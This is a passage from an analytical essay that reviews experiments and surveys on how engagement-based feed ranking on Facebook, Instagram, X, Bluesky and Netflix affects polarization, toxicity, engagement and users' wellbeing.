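The ranking also affects the chronological feed. People follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed, and those accounts may already write in whatever style the ranking promotes. If so, both feeds have come to contain more anger over the years, and comparing them today understates how much the ranking has changed what users see.

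### Whether survey answers are a better target

Recommendations based on engagement can differ from those based on survey answers. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose those based on their ideals and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

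This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank by stated preference, and for companies if people do come back. But the measures still differ on which recommendations were better. Enjoyment is part of a good life, and a service that always chose the worthy article over the entertaining one would be tiresome. Someone has to decide how much enjoyment should count, because another survey question won't settle it.

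People's answers also depend on the question. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that social media platforms shouldn't amplify hostile and divisive content. Yet when Milli's participants judged individual tweets, they objected mainly to hostility towards their own side. Both answers are stated preferences, but following one would produce a different feed from following the other. Some people may also ask for serious news because it sounds better than asking for gossip, which is one reason economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys.

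Another possibility is to let people set their own priorities. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave users a slider for each of the 19 values and re-ranked their feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of a random pair of posts about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected for unrelated rankings.

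But people recognized the feed they had asked for only 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% when several were. If users can't easily tell whether a feed follows their instructions, they will also have trouble noticing when it stops. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around values could turn into "value echo chambers", in which people see only what agrees with them. Milli's third feed had begun to do this with just twenty tweets.

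Survey answers are therefore another proxy. They are probably closer than clicks to what users want on reflection, but they may be no better for society, since many users are happy to read attacks on their opponents. They also haven't faced a hard test yet, because hardly anyone has had a reason to game them. A platform that ranked by survey answers would have to predict most of them from a few responses, and the posts it ranked highest would tend to be ones it had overrated. Creators would also learn which posts get a "yes". Publishers that once wrote headlines to start arguments might write headlines that sound important, and users could say they wanted those articles without reading them.

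## Randomized experiments that change what people see

Several teams have randomly assigned people to different feeds on real platforms to learn about lasting effects that audits can't show. Their results differ quite a lot.

### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta recruited Facebook and Instagram users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess and colleagues gave chronological feeds to a randomly chosen part of this group and left the others with ranked feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the results.

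People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both apps and liked, commented and reshared less. (Iyer gives the drop as 73%, but this looks like a mix-up with a companion study, in which people with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time than the average American user.) They spent some of that time on competitors instead, using TikTok 36% more and YouTube 20% more.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained about half as much uncivil content as the algorithmic feed, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%.

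Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds made no detectable change to affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. They had predicted that it would fall. They also found no detectable change in how far apart people were on issues, what people knew about the election, or whether they voted.

Other experiments in the same project also did not change attitudes. One reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another removed reshared posts, which Facebook's staff had blamed for spreading misinformation and toxicity. People saw less political news and spent about 5% less time on Facebook, but were no less polarized.

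These results count against the idea that ranking was steadily making adult Facebook users more hostile to each other, at least during those three months. They are weaker evidence about ranking in general, because a chronological feed is a rather poor alternative. Tech Policy Press's *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* points out that Facebook's stock of posts suits a ranked feed. Without ranking, users get posts from every group they ever joined, and posts from people who post all day aren't demoted. Users in the experiment liked this content less, so the ranked feed did better by users' own judgment, as it narrowly did in Milli's audit of Twitter.

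### The emergency measures

Meta changed the comparison feed while the experiment was running. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, so readers might think that Facebook's usual ranking filtered out untrustworthy content as well as the emergency version did. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24% after the election.

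The 24% drop is large, but probably not large enough to reverse the original finding. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length therefore had about 59. If the emergency measures reduced the ranked figure by 24% throughout, it would have been about 78 without them, which is still 22% lower than in the chronological feed.

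The measures could have affected only a little over half of the experiment, so this correction may be too big. But it may be too small, because a surge of false election stories could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

No similar correction exists for the attitude results. The experiment can't rule out that Facebook's ordinary ranking would have polarized people more than the emergency version did. Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the criticism alongside a letter from the original authors, whose paper had already warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Wagner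 had earlier called the studies rigorous but complained that Meta set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

The dispute also produced some evidence on the correction claim. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, Facebook could cut views of untrustworthy news by about a quarter within weeks when it wanted to. Some employees say the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. If so, the fix worked, but Facebook was unwilling to accept the lost growth.

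### Turning ranking on at X

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about three-quarters of the 4,965 American participants were already using the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, so some participants from each group switched and the rest kept the feed they had. X had no part in the study.

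The table gives the effect of each switch, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.140 SD | −0.055 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 SD | +0.035 SD |
| Calling investigations of Trump unacceptable | +0.083 SD | 0.000 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 SD | +0.007 SD |
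| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD | +0.002 SD |
| Low wellbeing | +0.033 SD | +0.010 SD |

The only statistically significant results in the table are the first four effects of turning ranking on. The shifts in opinion are small but noticeable. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

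The part of the experiment that turned ranking off had three times as many people as the part that turned it on, so a small sample can't explain why turning it off did nothing. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose a man who has used the chronological feed for years turns ranking on. X shows him posts from a conservative activist he has never heard of, he likes them, and he follows the activist. If he later goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see the activist's posts. Most users had already been through this by 2023, so turning ranking off changed their feeds less than one might expect.

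Data from participants' accounts fit this explanation. Among users who started with a chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched ranking on followed at least one conservative account by the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The researchers also worked out what each person would have seen in a chronological feed. The feeds of people who had switched ranking on would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. Switching ranking off made no significant difference to whom people followed.

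The claim that the effect lasts depends on comparing two groups that had chosen different feeds before the study began, because nobody in the study switched ranking on and then off again. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have differed in some unmeasured way that made them easier to influence.

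The same mechanism could explain the Facebook result. For years before 2020, Facebook's ranking had influenced which pages and groups people joined, so removing it for three months may have come too late to matter. This would be hard to test on Facebook, which has few long-term users of a chronological feed to switch to a ranked one.

These findings support only half of the user-change claim. Switching ranking on changed what some people believed and raised engagement, but this doesn't show that engagement rose because their beliefs changed. X's ranked feed is also 21.5% more likely to show posts from entertainment accounts, which would make it more engaging even if nobody's politics changed.

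### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one changes almost everything about the feed, so it can't show which kind of post matters. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of post. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed on X, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

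The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days and then spent a week on their assigned feed. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer than a control group did. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, so people saw 23% more, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees.

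Piccardi and colleagues compare these one-week shifts to about three years of rising hostility between American partisans. The national trend is slow, however, and a shift of two degrees out of a hundred is small. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of a hundred while people were reading, but there was no significant difference in emotions by the end of the study. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment finished, so they don't know how long the warmer feelings lasted.

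About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so bias from participants' expectations is less of a concern than in Project Mercury.

According to the preprint, the change had no significant effect on engagement, and any effect was probably small. The figures don't quite justify calling it small. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These drops of 38% and 16% could be noise in a sample this size, but losing a third of reshares would not be a small loss for a company. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

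Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried something similar for much longer. They split 9,386 participants between a control group and five new rankings, using a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X together for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the rankings had won a competition among researchers. One added articles from 95 credible news sources, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

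On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt a little cooler towards their own party. Only two rankings had significant effects individually: the one that added news, and one that favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Social trust also rose slightly. The rankings had no measurable effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for political violence.

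The new rankings' small benefit to society came with a slightly less pleasant experience for users. An index of user experiences fell by 0.038 SD, and the drop was larger (0.068 SD) for the ranking that added news, which was also one of the two that reduced polarization most. Stray and colleagues suggest that the added news may have upset people or displaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow.

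### Three feeds on Bluesky

In both of those experiments, researchers altered a company's ranking without knowing how it worked. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed, so William Brady and others could write the rankings themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes their study, which *Nature* published in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users who post constantly.

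The engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply mainly to outrage. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They were worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts differ on whether they guessed too high or too low.

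After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is good evidence for the divergence claim when the target is users' enjoyment.

The engagement ranking, however, did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so it is a weak stand-in for the systems at X or Meta, which have years of data and far more engineers. A stronger ranking might have shown people more outrage, or it might have learned that a given user prefers pictures of birds. The three feeds also differed in design, so comparing them can't test the turning-point claim.

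### The price of a less toxic feed

If toxic posts keep people on a platform, a company loses engagement by removing them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. According to a ProMarket article by one of them, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension for six weeks in the summer of 2022. For a random group of these users, the extension hid posts and comments that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

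These users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw and clicked fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. Engagement may have fallen partly because the extension removed posts without replacing them, which left users with less to read. Users also moved some of their time to other platforms, such as Reddit.

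Lower use doesn't show whether users were better or worse off, so the researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want to read similar posts again, reasoning that people ask for more to do something unpleasant. The answers were mixed, but for some toxic posts people both clicked more and wanted more money. This is close to the bowl of chips in Kleinberg's model, and it supports the divergence claim when the target is users' own welfare.

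Removing ranking altogether reduces toxicity but causes a much larger loss of engagement. Kalra (2024) describes an experiment with 5 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, in which some users got random posts instead of the ranked feed. Those users saw 27% less content attacking minorities, but their use of the app fell by 35%. Most of that drop probably has nothing to do with toxicity, because a random feed also ignores users' harmless interests, such as cricket.

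| Experiment | Change to the feed | Toxic or hostile content seen | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and others, Facebook | Chronological | Uncivil content almost halved | Much less time |
| Kalra, Indian video app | Random | −27% | −35% |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Facebook, X and YouTube | Toxic posts hidden | Lower | Facebook time −9% |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down | −91% | Likes −16% (not significant) |
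| Stray and colleagues, Facebook | Five new rankings | Varied by ranking | −22 seconds a day |
| Stray and colleagues, X | Five new rankings | Varied by ranking | +19 seconds a day |

The trade-off between toxicity and engagement therefore seems real, at least on Facebook, but its size depends heavily on the method. Re-ranking appears to reduce engagement less than hiding posts does, and both reduce it less than removing personalization. A 9% loss of time would probably be too much for most companies, since it is nearly twice what TikTok would accept from its screen-time tools. A loss of 22 seconds a day would be much easier for them to accept.

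The increase on X is the most surprising figure in the table, because if X's ranking already maximized time spent there, outsiders with a browser extension shouldn't have been able to raise it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without hurting their business. But the extension changed all three platforms at once, so people who found Facebook duller may have gone to X instead. The average gain on X was smaller than the combined losses on Facebook and Reddit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that X would gain if it adopted these rankings while Facebook stayed as it was.

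### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is the amount of political content available to re-rank. Links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, while about half of the posts in the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. The two figures are based on different definitions, but the gap is very large. Even a drastic change to Facebook's ranking therefore has little effect on most people's political reading.

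The experiments also changed people's feeds in different ways. X's ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from about 31% to 34%, which could plausibly change opinions on Ukraine without making people hate the other party more. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts most likely to cause that hatred, and people's feelings about the other party changed. Policy opinions about events in the news are probably also easier to change in a few weeks than party loyalty.

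Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. Stray and colleagues found a tiny average reduction in polarization, 0.027 SD. The published p-value for switching ranking on at X implies that the result is compatible with an increase in partisanship and polarization of up to about 0.03 SD. X's ranking could therefore have increased polarization by about as much as the new rankings reduced it, and a study with nearly 5,000 people would not have detected it.

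Longer experiments haven't produced larger effects so far. Hostility fell by about two degrees after a week in Piccardi's study, and the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees in a study that ran for up to six months. The studies tested different rankings, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that small effects build up over months. Stray and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and others, who tested "filter bubble" recommendations in experiments modelled on YouTube and found limited effects on polarization. A brief session on a simulated platform can rule out sudden changes in people's views, but it's too short to test the slow process of finding and following new accounts that seems to have mattered on X.

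Almost all of this evidence comes from American adults who agreed to take part, mostly around an election. The browser extensions also worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones. Participants could still see the normal feed on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

### Changing the feed for everyone

These experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's alone. This allows a clean comparison, but a company that adopted a new ranking would change everyone's feed at once, and the effects could be quite different.

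The 2020 Facebook study may have understated the effect of ranking because people's feeds depend on their friends' feeds. People with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found in their own ranked feeds and reshared, so ranking continued to influence what they saw.

Toxicity also seems to spread from what people read to what they write. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter reduces the toxicity people see by 10 units, and that each one-unit reduction in what they see reduces the toxicity of what they write by 0.2 units. If only a few people have the filter, the reduction in what they see is 10 units. If everyone has it, the milder posts reduce what people see by another 2 units, then by another 0.4, and so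 on, until the total reaches 12.5. An experiment on individuals would measure only the first 10 units.

Changing the ranking for everyone would also give publishers and politicians a reason to adapt, as Facebook's 2018 change did. Stray and colleagues expect this to help, since politicians and journalists would learn that constructive posts reach more people. They may be right, but people would also learn to game the new ranking. A model that demotes insults can be quite effective while nobody is trying to evade it, but much less so once campaign staff have learned to express contempt in polite language.

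The company's losses could also change with a wider rollout. People in these experiments could switch to an unchanged app, and they would have less reason to switch if every app changed together. But someone who uses Facebook less also comments less on friends' posts, which gives those friends less reason to come back.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how engagement would change if every user switched from a ranked to a chronological feed. The simulation assumes that a chronological feed shows people only the accounts they retweeted in the previous month, so its feeds are narrower than real ones. On average, each user made 1.5 fewer retweets, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. A company that tried the change in one of those months might conclude that chronological feeds were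 good for business.

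## Studies of whether users are better off with less use

Instead of changing the feed, several teams of economists have paid people to use social media less, then asked how they felt. These trials give the best estimates of how the apps affect users' mood, but using an app less changes much more than exposure to its ranking.

### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In 2018 the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, with two colleagues, paid a random group of American Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Among roughly 1,600 participants, deactivating raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the control group. People who were less happy at the start gained more.

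A much larger trial followed before the 2020 election, in the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, which reduces but doesn't remove the problem of expectations that affected Project Mercury.

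Afterwards, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The longer break improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the project tested.

These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to between the 52nd and 53rd. Averaged across both apps and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about 22% as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram effect is about 15% as large.

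Participants in the 2018 trial said they had spent much of the freed time offline. In 2020, software on some participants' phones recorded their app use. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day on the phone, but total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, all of which went to other apps. Participants spent a few more minutes on each of several alternatives, including TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat.

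The Instagram trial therefore measured how Instagram compares with its replacements. If Instagram and its replacements made people equally unhappy, the trial would show no effect, however harmful they were.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% completed the study. Anyone who wouldn't give up the app for $25 a week couldn't join, which excluded the people who value Facebook most and probably some of those who find it hardest to stop using it.

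### Habit and self-control

Feeling slightly better without an app doesn't prove that using it is a mistake. Someone might accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with a sister abroad. If people used an app more than they wanted to, that would be clearer evidence of a mistake. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) set out to measure this in *Digital Addiction*.

"Digital Addiction" defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that the person uses it more today than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation alone may be harmless, since practising the piano one day also makes it easier to sit down and play the next.

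In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less. Without any habit, their use would have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

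To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit. Somebody who always sticks to their plans would have no use for such a tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and people would give up $4.20 on average to have the tool for three weeks.

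A model combines the two results, assuming that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. Under that assumption, the problem directly accounts for 22 minutes of use a day. Those 22 minutes also strengthen the habit, which increases use the next day, and so on. With this effect included, the model implies that people without self-control problems would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a reduction of 31%.

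That estimate could be too low, because the limits probably didn't remove the whole problem. It could be too high if people set limits to please the researchers, whose surveys guided them through it, though 12 weeks is a long time to keep that up. The estimate also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that the time people spend on the apps changes linearly with the cost of using them.

People vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

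Kleinberg's model assumes that users can predict how their visits will go on average, and this is nearly right. The control group underestimated its use over the following three weeks by only about 4%. Many people seem to know roughly how much time they will spend on the apps but still can't limit it to the amount they want.

Nearly a third of measured use is time that people would rather not have spent, which supports the divergence claim to the extent that engagement stands in for users' considered wishes. But the experiment can't show that ranking caused that use. It covered web browsers, which don't rank a feed, and people also pick up their phones because of notifications or boredom.

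The brief distinguishes features that people would reject if they chose in advance from features they would gladly have more of. Both kinds increase time spent, just as both feeds in Kleinberg's model doubled engagement. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

### Paying for everyone to quit

An app can also make people worse off even if they have perfect self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students what payment they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students first named a price for quitting while everyone else carried on, then a price for quitting when the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to quit. Finally, they said how much they would want to be paid, or would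 pay, for the researchers to deactivate every participant's account, including their own.

| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Quitting when others are asked to quit | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The students' answers could have real consequences, because the researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation at any university where two-thirds of students signed up. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%.

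The $55 compares using TikTok with being the one person who doesn't, so it doesn't show that TikTok benefits its users, as economists would usually infer from their choice to use it. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24, because they would pay $24 for TikTok not to exist. Quitting alone would lower this by another $55, to −$79, so a rational student keeps using TikTok while wishing it didn't exist.

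Users in Kleinberg's model quit before an app harms them overall, but the model holds the value of their alternatives fixed. For these students, that value falls as more of their friends join, so they can stay on an app that leaves them worse off than if nobody had it. The most common reason the students gave for still using it was fear of missing out.

A company can therefore raise engagement by making life worse for people who don't use its product. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) recommend regulating features that do this, such as those that increase the division between people with and without accounts. Such a feature would look successful in an A/B test that measured only engagement.

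Oddly, the result implies that these students would, on average, be happiest if everyone else quit TikTok and they stayed. A student who would pay $24 for everyone to quit, but would want $39 to quit after the others had, must value the others' departure at $63, the sum of the two amounts. Bursztyn and colleagues note that this fits other evidence that people like having things that others don't.

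Some students' answers may also have reflected disapproval of TikTok, or of classmates who stare at their phones, and not only their own interests. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, and students still wanted a substantial payment for everyone to give those up. This makes a general dislike of technology companies an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against disapproval of TikTok in particular, since few people disapprove of maps. The sample was also selective, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

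If the trap is real, trials that pay scattered individuals to quit understate the benefit of everyone quitting together. The participants who left Facebook in 2020 felt slightly better even though their friends were still on it.

Australia is now trying something closer to having a whole group leave social media at once. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have risked fines of up to A$54.6 million if they fail to keep under-16s from having accounts. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports that the Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the government to evaluate the ban's effects.

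The evaluation will be hard to interpret. Only one in four teenagers planned to stop using social media when the ban began. If most of their friends found a way round it, the teenagers who obeyed would be like the student who quits alone. The ban also took effect nationwide on the same day, so no randomly chosen group of Australian teenagers kept their accounts for comparison.

### What users would lose

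There is also strong evidence that people value these services. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users for *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, asking how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform for a month, with a small chance that the researchers would hold them to their answer. The averages were $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. These answers imply that each platform benefits its American users by a total of $53 billion to $215 billion a year.

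Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, which is much less than the benefit from even the least valuable of the four platforms. People can use something more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

The estimates of benefit, including the $55 for TikTok, assume that everyone else keeps using the platform, so they may greatly overstate what users would lose if it disappeared. The overstatement is probably smaller for platforms such as LinkedIn, which people looking for work have a good reason to want to exist.

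These studies also don't show how much of a platform's value comes from ranking. Aral and colleagues attribute 23.7% of Facebook's value and 8.1% of X's to users' connections with particular people. Ranking may well contribute to the rest by helping people find good posts from strangers, but a search box or a well-run discussion group would also help them do that.

Netflix has come closer to isolating what ranking adds. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modeled what two million American users chose to watch from about 7,000 titles. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed which kinds of title Netflix promoted, and used it to predict how much people would watch under simpler recommenders.

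| Recommender | Predicted engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 |
| Most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 |
| The kind of personalized method Netflix used ten years earlier | 96 |
| Current system | 100 |

Better matching of titles to viewers accounted for far more of the effect of recommendations than simply showing a title on the screen. Titles that appeal strongly to a sizeable minority gained the most, which is what a useful recommender should achieve. If someone who loves Korean thrillers finds more of them, both their engagement and their enjoyment go up.

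But the researchers, most of whom work for Netflix, decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users. They expect people who keep subscribing to be generally better off, but they can't tell from their model whether a recommendation helped someone find a good film or merely made it easier to start another one. The table has four levels of increasingly effective recommendation, which would be enough to test the turning-point claim if somebody also measured viewers' satisfaction at each level.

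Researchers can put a money value on the benefit more easily in online shopping, because customers pay for what they choose. Buying a sofa is also better evidence of what someone wants than watching a video, because it costs far more. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and others, which found that personalized rankings substantially benefited shoppers compared with a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others.

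### Whether the ranking is to blame

A deactivation trial measures the effect of having an app compared with not having it. Testing the argument about proxies requires comparing the app under the company's current ranking with the same app with its content ranked for a different objective.

Deactivating an app and turning off only its ranking can have quite different effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that friends' photos improve a user's mood by 0.10 SD, notifications lower it by 0.06 and the ranking lowers it by 0.10. Deactivating the app then improves the user's mood by 0.06 SD, which understates the harm from the ranking. Now suppose that the ranking improves mood by 0.04 SD because it hides dull posts, while notifications and advertising lower it by 0.10. Deactivation again improves mood by 0.06 SD, but turning off only the ranking would make the user feel worse. A trial that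 only removes the app can't distinguish these cases.

The 2020 trial let people keep Messenger and WhatsApp, so they didn't lose private messages from friends, which slightly narrowed the possible explanations for its results. As in Project Mercury, they still lost far more than the ranking. Many then spent the freed time on TikTok or YouTube, which also recommend videos by predicted engagement, so they were still exposed to engagement ranking.

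Facebook's early history suggests that an app can make people unhappier without ranking a feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied its spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed, and estimated that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Students could still compare themselves with more popular classmates by looking at their profiles.

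Experiments that changed only the feed directly test the effect of the ranking objective. Neither X's ranked feed nor the five rankings tested by Stray and colleagues measurably changed wellbeing, though the experiments may have missed an effect as small as 0.06 SD. So far, there is little evidence that the ranking objective lowers wellbeing, even if using the app does.

A company could test it by randomly assigning users to different combinations of ranking and notifications, then asking the 2020 trial's three questions about mood. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, might also provide a reasonable test. It bars platforms from showing under-18s algorithmically curated feeds without a parent's consent, but lets them keep their accounts and friends. Comparing teenagers there with teenagers in neighbouring states would show more about the effects of ranking than Australia's ban can.

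### What small averages imply and hide

For the average adult user, these trials count against the severity claim, at least over a few weeks.

| What changed | Effect on mood or wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Colleges gained access to Facebook, 2004–05 | −0.085 SD |
| Four weeks without Facebook, 2018 | +0.09 SD |
| Five extra weeks without Facebook, 2020 | +0.060 SD |
| Five extra weeks without Instagram, 2020 | +0.041 SD (not significant after adjustment) |
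| 56 minutes a day less on six apps, 2020 | +0.09 SD |
| 22 minutes a day less on six apps, 2020 | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

If the severity claim is right, losses should also grow as the systems get better at raising engagement. Facebook had no feed to rank in 2004, and its ranking must have improved a lot by 2020, but the estimated harm didn't increase. This evidence is weak because the studies used different questions and different kinds of people. None of them covers the period since short videos took over much of social media.

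Cutting down on six apps at once improved wellbeing at least as much as quitting Facebook entirely, possibly because people couldn't earn the payment for cutting down by switching from Facebook to YouTube. But the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, and the effects on happiness, depression and anxiety were not significant.

An average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone who left Facebook felt very slightly better. It could also mean that 6% of them improved by a full standard deviation, more than three times the average effect of psychological treatment, and the rest did not change. The second possibility would be a serious problem affecting millions of people.

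In the 2020 trial, the effects may have differed between groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group defined by age and sex. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Unlike in 2018, people who were unhappier at the start didn't benefit significantly more.

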